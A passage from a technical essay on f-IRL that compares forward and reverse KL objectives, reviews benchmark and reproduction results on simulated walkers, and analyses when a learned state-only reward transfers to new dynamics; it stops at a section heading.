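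If the network can represent the target, forward and reverse KL have the same solution. Otherwise, reverse KL has the stronger guarantee, because reducing it on average over suitably weighted states improves the policy. Reducing forward KL can make the policy worse, though a large enough reduction helps under extra assumptions. In small continuous-action problems, reverse KL sometimes converged faster but got stuck in poor local solutions. Forward KL kept the policy more variable and so explored more, but the final policy was worse. With discrete actions and on standard benchmarks, Chan and colleagues found no significant difference. They suspect that the action values in those benchmarks mostly have one peak.

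They observe that forward KL is convex in the parameters of a policy that assigns each action a probability proportional to exp(parameter), while reverse KL generally is not. In f-IRL with one-step runs and a tabular reward, the agent's state distribution has this same form, so forward KL is convex in the reward. Convexity is no longer guaranteed when runs have several steps and different runs can reach the same state.

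They also classify soft actor-critic, the algorithm that trains f-IRL's policy, as a reverse KL method. So even when f-IRL matches state marginals under forward KL, it still fits the policy under reverse KL. Ni and colleagues' policy network outputs the centre and width of one Gaussian, which a squashing function then limits to the allowed actions. If two directions are equally good from some state, the policy may settle on one of them. The outer loop would then raise the reward in the other direction, and the policy might switch to it instead of dividing its runs between the two. A policy network that can represent several separate action choices would address this problem more directly than a different outer divergence.

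The second challenge is GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They study fine-tuning, where a learner maximises reward minus β times its KL divergence from a reference policy. With reverse KL as the penalty, as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) sets out, this is the same as minimising reverse KL to

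$$\pi^*\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\exp(r/\beta)$$

Suppose two answers are both correct and earn equal reward, but the reference policy produces the first 100 times as often as the second. Then π\* also produces the first 100 times as often, whatever β is. If their rewards instead differ by 0.1 and β = 0.02, the exponential multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-reward answer by about 148. Even a perfect optimiser would produce almost no variety when the target has almost none. GX-Chen and colleagues find that both KL directions tend to specify concentrated targets under common settings, such as a weak penalty or equal rewards for all correct answers. They conclude that the objective causes the collapse, whichever algorithm optimises it, and propose rescaling the rewards so that the target distribution has several modes.

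*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* gives an example in which reverse KL keeps both modes. With a suitably chosen reward, π\* is a mixture of two Gaussians, and that mixture is the exact solution to the reverse KL problem. Reverse KL drops a mode only when the policy cannot represent both or the optimiser gets stuck.

Other recent work supports this. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure to collapse to maximising expected return, and a KL penalty only opposes that pressure. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used exact calculations to compare entropy, forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon penalties on a finite task with several correct solutions. Each penalty either reduced correctness or let the policy drift further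 from the reference's mix of correct solutions than the paper's own method did.

State-marginal matching avoids part of this problem, because the designer or the recording supplies the target distribution directly. The concentration can return when a new agent is trained on the learned reward, because the entropy bonus is, up to a constant, a KL penalty towards a uniformly random policy, with α in place of β. Suppose the reward at one of two goals is 0.1 too high, and each run spends 20 steps at the goal it reaches. With deterministic dynamics and a fixed start, the error multiplies the odds of reaching that goal by exp(2/α). This is 7.4 at α = 1, the setting for the reaching arm, and about 22,000 at α = 0.2, the setting for the walkers. A small reward error can therefore leave the other goal almost never reached, even if the reward was learned with forward KL.

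### Safety limits, several goals and exploration

Reverse KL is the best of the three objectives for states an agent should never enter, because its h_f has no upper limit. Under forward KL, h_f is 0.99 above its value at a perfect match for a state the agent visits 100 times as often as the expert does, and 1 above it for a state the expert never visits, so the learner can hardly distinguish a rare state from a forbidden one.

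*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) measured a similar contrast with a Gaussian reference and a policy that puts 5% of its probability in a new mode six standard deviations away. When the policy also had a small harmless shift, adding the new mode raised forward KL from 0.043 to 0.094 and reverse KL from 0.043 to 0.745. Moving the mode further away increased reverse KL but left the effect on forward KL at about 0.05. Reverse KL would therefore show new behaviour in a trained agent far more clearly.

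Even so, a low reverse KL does not guarantee safety. Merging states into groups never increases an f-divergence, a fact Ke and colleagues use in one of their proofs, so the divergence limits how long an agent can spend in a forbidden region. If the target gives the region one millionth of the time and the agent's reverse KL is 0.48, the agent could still spend up to 4.9% of its steps there. A forward KL of 0.48 would allow up to 38%. Guaranteeing less than 0.1% would require a reverse KL below about 0.006, which is impossible if the agent cannot closely match the rest of the target. Ke and colleagues suggest adding known constraints, such as obstacles, as a separate penalty, which is a better way to impose important limits.

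Sharper targets also cause problems under reverse KL. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) found that KL terms and gradients exploded as the behaviour model's variance shrank towards zero, which made training unstable. A narrow hand-written Gaussian carries a similar risk. At the far side of the reaching arm's disc, 0.42 units from the goal, the squared-distance term in −log ρ_E is 35. Halving the target's standard deviation raises it to 141.

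Forward KL is the best fit when an agent has to serve several goals, but its gradient includes a goal only if the agent reaches it during training. Recorded trajectories to each goal, or some training runs that start near each one, would help. A designer can also check the result by measuring reverse KL or Jensen-Shannon divergence. With two equal, well-separated goals, an agent that abandons one has a reverse KL of at least 0.69 and a Jensen-Shannon divergence of at least 0.216, so a lower value of either means that the agent still visits both. If any one goal would do, writing a target with only one goal is simpler than relying on reverse KL to pick one.

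Although reverse KL is usually called mode-seeking, minimising it with a uniform target spreads the agent's visits as evenly as possible, because it equals the logarithm of the number of states minus the entropy of those visits. The Fetch robot's wide-ranging pushes came from this objective. However, reverse KL penalises gaps less than forward KL does. If an agent covers half a room evenly and never enters the other half, its reverse KL is only 0.69, while its forward KL is infinite. Forward KL is therefore the stricter check for unvisited states, even for an agent trained with reverse KL.

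## How well the method imitates in the environment it was trained in

Copying a gait should be easier than matching a hand-written target with two goals. The learner has the same body as the expert and a recording to learn from, so it can match the expert almost exactly, and the choice of divergence should matter little. Ni and colleagues tested this kind of imitation in 2020 on four simulated bodies: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, the flat, two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant.

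They trained an expert on each task's true reward and recorded 1, 4 or 16 of its best trajectories. Each method learned from these trajectories without seeing the true reward. The score is the agent's *return* (its total true reward over an episode) divided by the expert's return. Scores are averaged over the last tenth of training and across three runs with different random seeds.

The true reward in these tasks depends mainly on forward speed, so a high score shows that the agent runs well but is only indirect evidence that its state marginal matches the expert's. Ni and colleagues do not report divergence values for these tasks.

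### Results from a single trajectory

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-IRL, forward KL | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| f-IRL, Jensen-Shannon | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| f-IRL, reverse KL | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| MaxEnt IRL | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| f-MAX, reverse KL | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| AIRL | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

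The f-IRL variants and MaxEnt IRL are within 0.02 of each other on the first three bodies, with a larger gap only on Ant. The close agreement on the first three is expected because the two methods share a solution whenever the expert is realizable.

Ni and colleagues say that f-IRL outperforms all baselines on most tasks. This claim is generous because it rests on comparing the best of three f-IRL variants with a single version of each baseline. Excluding Ant, there are nine comparisons with MaxEnt IRL, covering three bodies with three different numbers of recorded trajectories each. The best f-IRL variant leads by more than 0.02 in two of them, Walker2d with 4 trajectories and HalfCheetah with 16.

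f-IRL's lead over f-MAX is larger, but Ni and colleagues restricted every baseline's reward or discriminator to states, whereas f-MAX normally compares state-action pairs. They also found f-MAX very sensitive to its settings. It needed normalised observations to work on three of the tasks but worked on HalfCheetah only without them. f-IRL used the same settings on all four tasks, except for a larger reward network on Ant. Their description doesn't make clear whether MaxEnt IRL also had the larger network, which matters because Ant is the only task where f-IRL pulls ahead of MaxEnt IRL.

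### What three seeds can support

The Ant averages hide very uneven runs. These are the raw returns, with the standard deviation after each. The expert scored about 5,900.

| Method | 1 trajectory | 4 trajectories | 16 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| f-IRL, forward KL | 4,860 ± 303 | 4,862 ± 452 | 4,971 ± 287 |
| f-IRL, Jensen-Shannon | 4,590 ± 1,091 | 4,745 ± 349 | 4,342 ± 1,297 |
| f-IRL, reverse KL | 3,707 ± 2,278 | 4,815 ± 376 | 4,814 ± 362 |
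| MaxEnt IRL | 3,179 ± 2,721 | 4,171 ± 1,912 | 4,785 ± 482 |
| f-MAX, reverse KL | 3,585 ± 256 | 3,811 ± 253 | 3,654 ± 404 |

The low averages may well reflect one failed run each rather than a generally worse gait. Two runs near 5,000 and one near 1,100 would give a mean of 3,707 with a spread of 2,278. For MaxEnt IRL, two runs near 4,750 and one near zero would fit. Other patterns are possible, since Ni and colleagues do not list the individual runs.

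With three runs per method, the standard error of the difference between forward KL and MaxEnt IRL is about 1,600 points, and the difference itself is 1,681. Forward KL leads reverse KL by 1,153, with a standard error of about 1,300. Neither gap is convincing. The lead over f-MAX is 1,275 with a standard error of about 230, which is much harder to put down to luck. (These are rough figures, because the published spreads mix variation between seeds with variation over the final iterations.)

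The reverse KL result is therefore weak evidence that mode-seeking hurts on Ant. With 4 trajectories, all three variants score between 0.81 and 0.83, and with 16, Jensen-Shannon scores lowest. If the divergence had a real effect, the ranking should not change like this with the number of trajectories. The evidence that forward KL was consistent looks fairly solid, since its spread was below 500 for every number of trajectories.

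MaxEnt IRL catches up with f-IRL as the recording grows, improving from 0.54 to 0.71 to 0.81. Any advantage f-IRL has on Ant is mostly that it is more reliable when data are scarce.

### Training a new policy on the frozen reward

An agent that imitates well at the end of training does not prove that its reward is stationary. Each round starts with the policy from the previous round, so the final policy reflects every earlier reward as well as the last one. GAIL can also produce an agent that imitates well, even though its training signal is useless afterwards.

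The direct test of the final reward is to freeze it, discard the policy, and train a new one from scratch. This is harder than the last rounds of training because a new walker falls over almost at once and spends its early steps in states that the expert does not visit and the trained agent no longer visits. Late reward updates used no examples from those states, so the reward there depends on earlier updates and on how the network generalises. If the reward for lying on the floor happens to be high, the new agent may never learn to walk.

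Ni and colleagues ran this test with rewards learned from one trajectory and trained each new SAC agent to convergence. They averaged f-IRL's results over its three variants, so the table also shows the three-variant average for the original policies.

| | f-IRL: original policy | f-IRL: new policy | MaxEnt IRL: original policy | MaxEnt IRL: new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
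| Walker2d | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.94 | 1.02 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Ant | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.79 |

With both f-IRL and MaxEnt IRL, the new policies do about as well as the originals or better, so the rewards do not depend on the policy they were learned with. This is the paper's best evidence for its central claim, at least in an unchanged environment. It doesn't favour f-IRL over MaxEnt IRL, though, because each is ahead on some bodies and the paper reports the ratios without any measure of spread.

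MaxEnt IRL's score on Ant may have risen from 0.54 to 0.79 because some of the original runs had found a good reward that the policy had not yet learned to optimize fully. Each round trains the policy for only ten episodes. Or the frozen reward may have come from one of the more successful runs. Either way, the original score understates the quality of the rewards that MaxEnt IRL can learn.

Ni and colleagues did not compare against agents retrained on the final, frozen discriminator from f-MAX, so the claim that such signals fail this test is supported here only by theory.

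AIRL should have been the most informative comparison, because it also promises a reusable reward. Ni and colleagues replaced its original policy learner with SAC, so that all methods used the same one, and then tuned learning rates and buffer sizes for each body. AIRL still failed everywhere except HalfCheetah, where it reached 0.19. They tested its frozen reward only on HalfCheetah, where a new policy trained on it scored −0.03. Because that reward came from a run that never learned to imitate, the result is weak evidence about the rewards AIRL produces when it works.

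### Later runs by other groups

Zeng and colleagues ran f-IRL again in 2022 as a baseline for ML-IRL, their maximum-likelihood method. They used Ni and colleagues' published code and expert data, with six seeds instead of three, and added a humanoid body. In 2025, Chen and colleagues ran f-IRL five times per task as a baseline for PIRO, their method that limits each change to the reward. The table shows both papers' single-trajectory returns as shares of the expert's return. The 2022 ML-IRL column is for the version with a state-only reward, the closest match to f-IRL.

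| | f-IRL, 2022 | ML-IRL, 2022 | f-IRL, 2025 | ML-IRL, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Walker2d | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Ant | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.91 |
| Humanoid | 0.98 | 1.01 | 0.09 | 1.01 |

The 2022 results broadly confirm the original ones. f-IRL again imitated well from one trajectory and clearly beat GAIL, which scored 0.19 on Ant and 0.21 on Walker2d. More trajectories hardly helped f-IRL. Its Ant returns were 4,572, 4,682 and 4,574 with 1, 5 and 10 trajectories, while GAIL's rose from 1,154 with 1 to 4,234 with 10. f-IRL's advantage on Ant was therefore small with 10 trajectories, but on HalfCheetah and Humanoid it was about as large with 10 as with 1.

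The 2022 results did not reproduce f-IRL's lead over maximum likelihood on Ant. State-only ML-IRL, a close relative of MaxEnt IRL, scored 4,675 ± 26, and f-IRL scored 4,572 ± 170. A version of ML-IRL whose reward also depends on the action reached 4,984, so learning without the expert's actions may lower the score on Ant. But on HalfCheetah, that version scored the lowest of the three.

(The HalfCheetah expert scored 5,098 in the 2022 tables and about 12,260 in 2020, even though the Hopper, Walker2d and Ant experts have identical scores in both. Zeng and colleagues must have used a different HalfCheetah recording, so those scores are not comparable between the papers.)

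In the 2025 result, by contrast, f-IRL barely learned. Its return on Ant was 980, and an ant that stands still collects roughly 1,000 points per episode for staying upright. Its return on HalfCheetah, which has no such bonus, was −0.7. Both returns suggest that the agent hardly moved. GAIL scored higher than f-IRL on all five bodies.

f-IRL's score of 0.17 probably does not reflect the method itself, since the closely related ML-IRL scored 0.91. The gap more likely comes from the implementation or the settings. Chen and colleagues kept the original hyperparameters except for batch sizes and training steps, which they made equal for all methods, and they used a newer version of the simulated tasks. f-IRL also relies on a density-ratio classifier, which ML-IRL does not need. Any of these might be the cause.

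Results differ widely between implementations, even for simple methods. All three groups trained behaviour cloning on the Ant recording that Ni and colleagues published. With one trajectory, it scored −114 in 2020, 760 in 2022 and 1,632 in 2025. GAIL's Walker2d return was 1,113 in 2022 and 4,158 in 2025. In each paper, the group proposing a new method also ran the baselines, and probably knew its own method best. AIRL is the exception because it fails consistently. Zeng and colleagues left it out of their imitation results because it did so poorly, and Chen and colleagues got 0.18 on HalfCheetah, almost the same as in 2020.

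Later work has only partly reproduced the original ranking. One of the two later groups confirmed that f-IRL beats GAIL when given a single recording, but the other found the reverse. Neither found that f-IRL beats maximum likelihood. Both report only one f-IRL score per task, so the three seeds from 2020 are still the only evidence for how the three divergences rank on Ant. f-IRL's score on Ant is also no longer high by comparison, since PIRO slightly exceeded the expert's return there in Chen and colleagues' own runs.

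None of these results comes from a physical robot. Ni and colleagues argue that f-IRL should be no harder to run on one than guided cost learning, which has worked on real robots. Their reasons are that f-IRL matches or beats MaxEnt IRL in simulation and needs little tuning. The failure in 2025, with only a few settings changed, makes the claim about tuning less convincing.

### Adding a learned reward to a task's own reward

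A stationary reward can also guide an agent with another task in the same environment. Ni and colleagues tested this in a 6 × 6 room where a point starts in one corner. The point earns 1 for reaching a tiny region in the opposite corner and 0.1 for reaching either of the other two corners. SAC on its own always ended up with one of the small rewards.

They then added the reward that f-IRL had learned for visiting the whole room evenly, in the form

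$$r(s,a,s')=r_{\mathrm{task}}(s,a,s')+\lambda\big(\gamma\,r_{\mathrm{prior}}(s')-r_{\mathrm{prior}}(s)\big)$$

where r_prior is the learned reward, γ the discount factor and λ the weight on the guidance. The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher learned reward and loses when it moves back, so circling brings no profit and the best policy for the task stays the same. The learned reward increases with distance from the start, which draws the agent outwards. With this guidance, SAC found the far corner over a wider range of weights and temperatures. The rewards from f-IRL and MaxEnt IRL looked similar, so this use does not separate them either.

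*Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) also combines the two kinds of reward. Its method lowers a learned reward where a checker has flagged a problem, and f-IRL is one of the baselines. Every agent also receives the task's true reward, so the scores do not measure imitation. On HalfCheetah, SAC without demonstrations reached 10,125, well above the demonstrator's 7,582.

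Adding f-IRL's reward to the true reward clearly helped on Swimmer, a simulated body that moves through fluid. SAC alone scored 78 ± 15 after 500,000 steps, while SAC with f-IRL scored 329 ± 17, close to the demonstrator's 360. A bonus for visiting unfamiliar states raised SAC's score only to 98, so f-IRL's gain did not come from extra exploration alone. On Hopper, f-IRL made no difference (3,464 against 3,459). On Ant, it raised the average over five seeds from 2,807 to 3,454, but the exploration bonus raised it to 4,018 without demonstrations.

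## When a state-only reward carries over to new dynamics

New walkers trained on f-IRL's frozen rewards ran about as well as the originals, but they had the same bodies and the same floor. A reward can pass that test and still mislead an agent once the dynamics change. The best-understood cause is *potential shaping*, which adds a term built from some function Φ of the state:

$$\hat r(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

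Ni and colleagues used this form to add a learned reward to a task's own reward. Over a long discounted run, all the added terms cancel except −Φ(s₀). That term is the same for every policy, so the optimal policy does not change.

The shaping terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) cancel under any dynamics if s′ is the state the agent actually reaches. They may not cancel if the learner stores them as a function of the state and action. If the old dynamics are deterministic and take s and a to T(s, a), the stored term is γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s), which still uses the old next state after the dynamics change.

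Fu and colleagues illustrate this with three states, which can be pictured as a junction and two rooms. At the junction, button a takes the robot to room A and button b takes it to room B. The robot then returns to the junction and chooses again. The true reward is +1 in A and −1 in B. With Φ equal to 1 in A, −1 in B and 0 at the junction, and no discounting, shaping turns this into +1 for pressing a, −1 for pressing b and 0 in the rooms. A robot trained on either reward learns to press a. If the buttons are rewired so that a leads to B and b leads to A, a robot trained on the true reward learns to press b, while one trained on the shaped reward keeps pressing a and ends up in B every time.

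An unrestricted AIRL discriminator ends up with the reward log π_E(a | s), which has the same fault when the dynamics are deterministic. In that case, this reward is the true reward shaped by the soft value V, and it rewards each action according to how often the expert chose it in the old environment.

A state-only reward cannot depend on which action the agent takes, which is the main reason to expect it to transfer. However, a reward does not have to be state-only to work under all dynamics. For example, r(s) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) depends on the next state and still gives the right policy under any dynamics. Fu and colleagues claim that any reward that works under all dynamics must be state-only, and Ni and colleagues repeat this, but the proof covers only rewards that depend on the action.

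### The recovery theorem

Ni and colleagues claim that f-IRL recovers the true reward up to a constant. They take the proof from AIRL, where it relies on a property of the dynamics called *decomposability*. Two states are linked if some state can reach both of them in one step. Links also chain, so if s₁ is linked to s₂ and s₂ to s₃, then s₁ is linked to s₃. The dynamics are decomposable if every state is linked to every other.

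The theorem applies when the true reward r(s) and the learned reward r′(s) both depend only on the state. If the dynamics are decomposable and both rewards have the same soft-optimal policy, r′ equals r plus a constant. Adding a constant to the reward in every state doesn't change the soft-optimal policy as long as all runs have the same length, so r′ also gives the right behaviour under any other dynamics.

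The proof starts from the soft values Q. Two rewards have the same soft-optimal policy exactly when their Q values differ by some amount f(s) that is the same for every action. Substituting this into the equation that defines Q gives

$$r'(s)-r(s)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(s')\mid s,a\big]-f(s)\qquad\text{for every action }a$$

The left side does not depend on the action, so the expected value of f at the next state cannot either. With deterministic dynamics, each action leads to a single next state, so f must be equal at all the states that the agent can reach from s in one step. Applying this equality across linked states shows that f is a constant k everywhere, so r′ = r − (1 − γ)k.

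The expert chooses directly between linked states, and its choices show how it values one relative to the other. If the dynamics are decomposable, a chain of these comparisons connects all the states.

### A chessboard that hides part of the reward

Suppose a piece on a chequered board moves one square up, down, left or right at every step. Each move takes it to a square of the opposite colour, so squares of the same colour are linked to each other, but no black square is linked to a white one.

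Adding c to the reward of every black square and subtracting c from every white one changes the totals of all runs with the same start and length by the same amount, because these runs visit the same number of black squares. The soft-optimal policy therefore stays the same, so no recording of the expert, however long, is enough to determine c.

The difference matters once the agent can stand still. Suppose the true reward is zero everywhere, c = 1, and the edges of the board wrap round so that every square has four neighbours. An agent trained on the true reward still spends equal time on each colour. Over a long run, an agent trained on the altered reward spends 64% of its time on black squares at α = 1 and 99.9% at α = 0.2.

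If the expert had been able to stand still, its behaviour would have determined c. From a white square it could then either stay on white or move to black, which links the two colours. Fu and colleagues mention adding the option to stay put as one way to make dynamics decomposable.

Ni and colleagues call the condition mild and state that all their environments can satisfy it, but they do not show this. Simple mechanics can violate it, as in the case of a cart with position x and velocity v. At each step of length h, the cart's motor sets a new velocity v′, and the cart then moves to x′ = x + hv′. Whatever the motor does, x′ − hv′ equals the old position, so two states that imply different previous positions are never linked. For any function g, adding γg(x) − g(x − hv) to the reward leaves behaviour unchanged, because x − hv is the previous position and the added term is therefore potential-based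 shaping with g as the potential.

For the cart, this does little harm. The equation x′ = x + hv′ still holds with a heavier cart or a weaker motor, so the extra term still cancels. On the chessboard, the new option breaks the pattern that hid c. Decomposability guarantees transfer to all dynamics, but a reward can transfer to particular new dynamics without it.

### Random outcomes

Fu and colleagues state the theorem without requiring deterministic dynamics, and Ni and colleagues copy it in that form. But the step from "the expected value of f is equal" to "f is equal" is valid only when each action has one outcome. Fu and colleagues do assume determinism in a separate theorem about AIRL's own reward network.

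The earlier example with states A, B and C shows that the assumption is necessary. Action a leads to A, and action b leads to B or C with equal probability. If the robot has this choice at every step, in every state, all three states are linked. One possible reward is 2 at B and 0 elsewhere, and another is 1 at B and C and 0 at A. Action b earns 1 on average under both, so the two rewards have the same soft-optimal policy, although they don't differ by a constant. If new dynamics let the robot choose directly between B and C, at α = 1 it goes to B 88% of the time under the first reward and 50% under the second.

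*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives a corrected list of conditions for AIRL. The true reward, the learned reward and the shaping term must all depend only on the state. The dynamics must be deterministic and decomposable, meaning that links connect all states, and training must reach its exact optimum. For random dynamics, Kang replaces decomposability with the stronger requirement that only a constant function has the same expected next value under every action.

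When the dynamics are random, AIRL may also be unable to reach its exact optimum, because its shaping term depends on which next state occurs, while the expert's action probabilities do not. f-IRL avoids this problem because it has no shaping term, but its gradient is only approximate under random dynamics.

The stronger requirement is often easy to meet. With |S| states and |A| actions, it imposes |S|(|A| − 1) equations on |S| − 1 unknown differences in f. If the transition probabilities have no special structure, the only solution is a constant f. Fu and colleagues tested AIRL on random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, which gives 48 equations for 15 unknowns. The state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant, while a version whose reward could depend on the action recovered a shaped reward. The A, B, C example fails the requirement because its probabilities are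 equal at every step, and the chessboard fails it because of its colours.

*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes a different test. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou average the dynamics over the expert's actions to get a single state-to-state transition matrix P, and claim that the reward is identified up to a constant exactly when P − I has rank |S| − 1. They use random matrix theory to show that large random matrices almost always meet this condition. If each row of P is drawn uniformly from all possible distributions, one singular value of P − I is zero and the rest are close to 1. They report similar results when the positions of some obstacles are known. They conclude that AIRL's transfer failures come from unstable training rather than ambiguity in the reward.

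The chessboard is a counterexample to the test. A soft-optimal expert can get from any square to any other, which is enough to give P − I rank 63 on 64 squares, yet c remains undetermined. The theorem depends on each action separately having the same expected f, and averaging over actions drops that requirement. Random matrices also model a robot poorly, because they allow a jump from any state to any other in one step. Zhang and colleagues may still be right that unstable training causes many failures, but their rank test does not rule out ambiguity.

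### From equal marginals to equal policies

The theorem assumes that the learned reward already produces the expert's *policy*. f-IRL is designed only to match the expert's state marginal, and Ni and colleagues do not explain why matching the marginal should also reproduce the policy. In general it does not, and the clockwise and counterclockwise walkers are a counterexample. It does if the expert is soft-optimal for some state-only reward at the learner's temperature.

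Let r₁ be the expert's reward and r₂ the learned one, with soft-optimal policies π₁ and π₂ that have the same state marginal. Write R₁(π) for the expected total of r₁ under π, and H(π) for its expected total entropy. Because π₁ is optimal for r₁,

$$R_1(\pi_1)+\alpha H(\pi_1)\ \ge\ R_1(\pi_2)+\alpha H(\pi_2)$$

The expected total of a state-only reward depends only on the state marginal, which π₁ and π₂ share, so R₁(π₁) = R₁(π₂). Since π₁ is soft-optimal for r₁, it follows that H(π₁) ≥ H(π₂). The same argument with r₂ gives the opposite inequality, so the two entropies are equal and π₂ is also soft-optimal for r₁. Each reward has only one soft-optimal policy, so the two policies are the same in every state the agent can reach.

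This argument works for both deterministic and random dynamics, but it requires the marginal to weight time steps in the same way as the objective. Ni and colleagues meet this requirement by defining both with equal weights over a fixed number of steps. A learner that discounts later rewards but matches an undiscounted marginal meets it only approximately.

Together with the recovery theorem, this supports Ni and colleagues' claim under more conditions than they list. The expert must be soft-optimal for a state-only reward at the learner's temperature, the marginals must match exactly, and the dynamics must meet the conditions above.

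### A direction that no state-only reward can express

In one example, five states form a ring. An agent starts in a random state and moves one state clockwise or counterclockwise at each step. The expert always moves clockwise and spends a fifth of its time in each state, so its state marginal is uniform.

Under a constant reward, the soft-optimal policy chooses each direction half the time, so the agent, like the expert, spends a fifth of its time in each state. Every f-divergence between their state marginals is therefore zero, and f-IRL stops even though the two policies are very different. The dynamics don't cause this failure, because all the states are linked on a ring with an odd number of states.

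A better optimiser would not help. Number the states 1 to 5 in clockwise order and let W(s) be the value of arriving at s, including all future reward and entropy. The soft-optimal policy satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi(\text{clockwise}\mid s)}{\pi(\text{counterclockwise}\mid s)}=\frac{W(s+1)-W(s-1)}{\alpha}$$

The right side sums to zero over all five states because each W appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the agent prefers clockwise in some states, it must prefer counterclockwise in others. No state-only reward can therefore make it prefer clockwise everywhere, and the marginal-to-policy argument doesn't apply to this expert.

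The remedy, as in the earlier circling example, is to add information to the state. If the state also records the direction of the last move, a reward of 1 for having just moved clockwise makes the agent go clockwise 99.3% of the time at α = 0.2. Simulated walkers have velocity in their state, so a state-only reward can favor running in a particular direction. For any other task, the designer has to check that the state contains everything the expert cares about.

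### What even a perfect match leaves open

Some experts' rewards depend on their actions as well as their states. Suppose the expert avoids a ramp only because climbing it takes large torques. A state-only learner can account for this only by giving the ramp a low reward. If someone later installs a hoist that lifts the robot up the ramp, the robot no longer needs large torques, but the learned reward still penalizes the ramp. The expert's true reward in the standard walking tasks penalizes large torques, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them.

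Economists have a way to handle such costs, which Kang traces to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). They assume that the reward of one action in each state is already known. In a classic study of when to replace a bus engine, that action is the replacement, whose price is on record. If the known reward is zero for action a₀ and α = 1, the soft values satisfy

$$V(s)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\mid s,a_0\big]-\log\pi_E(a_0\mid s)$$

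Every term except V is known or measurable, and the equation has one solution. Then Q(s, a) = V(s) + log π_E(a | s), and subtracting the discounted future value from Q gives the reward of every action. This method works with random dynamics and without decomposability, but it requires the expert's action probabilities π_E, which f-IRL does not have.

The learner also recovers the reward only relative to the temperature α. Doubling both r and α leaves the policy unchanged under any dynamics, so an error in the assumed α does no harm if the new agent trains with the same assumed value. The error matters if someone adds the learned reward to another reward, such as a fixed bonus for finishing a task, because the learned reward may then have the wrong weight.

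The unknown constant in the learned reward can also matter when runs differ in length, as in walking tasks that end when the robot falls. If the reward is about −1 per step, the robot gets a higher total by falling early, while at +1 per step it gets a higher total by staying upright. Both rewards may fit the same fixed-length recordings equally well.

The learned reward may also be unreliable in states that the expert could not reach. If a room was locked during the recording, any reward inside it fits the data, so the reward that the network assigns there depends only on how the network generalises. Once the door is unlocked, the agent can enter the room and receive that reward.

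Limited data have a similar effect on states that the expert could reach but almost never did. At α = 0.2, an expert takes a route worth 2 less than its favourite about once for every 22,000 times it takes the favourite. For a route worth 3 less, the figure is about once in 3.3 million. Neither route is likely to appear in 16 recorded runs, so the agent cannot learn from them which is better. It needs to know this if the favourite route is blocked in the new environment. The recovery theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes an exact match and does not bound the reward error when the match is only close.

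### Why a second environment helps

For rewards that may depend on the action, a single environment always leaves some ambiguity. Two rewards have the same soft-optimal policy exactly when they differ by

$$r_1(s,a)-r_2(s,a)=\Phi(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(s')\mid s,a\big]$$

for some function Φ. Kang credits this result to Magnac and Thesmar and, in the language of entropy-regularised learning, to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021). Φ can be any function of the state, so there is one free number per state, and more recordings from the same environment cannot determine it.

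The expected value in this formula depends on the dynamics. If the learner also sees the expert under different dynamics, the difference between the two rewards has to satisfy the formula in both environments, with a different expected value in each. Most differences that satisfy it in one environment do not satisfy it in the other.

Suppose, for example, that the robot with two buttons presses one button per run and α = 1. Pressing a is worth x and being in room A is worth y, while button b and room B are worth nothing. With the original wiring, a leads to A and the log-odds of pressing a are x + y. With the wires swapped, a leads to B and the log-odds are x − y. Either environment alone gives one equation in two unknowns, but together they determine both x and y.

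| Presses a, original wiring | Presses a, swapped wiring | Value of pressing a (x) | Value of room A (y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 12% | 0 | 2 |
| 88% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 88% | 88% | 2 | 0 |

A second environment helps identify c only if it lets the expert stay on the same colour from one step to the next, for example by standing in place. A second chessboard with a few blocked squares does not help, because every move still changes the colour.

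According to Villin and colleagues, three earlier papers show that two sufficiently different environments can be enough: Cao, Cohen and Szpruch; Rolland and colleagues (2022), on learning from multiple experts; and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), on transferability. The third paper also compares the parts of the reward that each environment leaves undetermined. A reward transfers well to a new environment if the expert's behaviour in the old one determined the parts that matter in the new one.

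These results use the expert's actions or its full policy, so they do not directly cover a method that uses only state marginals. The marginal-to-policy argument suggests that f-IRL could be extended to learn one reward for several environments by minimising the sum of the divergences. If the expert is soft-optimal for a state-only reward and the state marginals match in every environment, the policies also match, so each extra environment adds the same constraints as it would with recorded actions.

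### Choosing where to watch the expert

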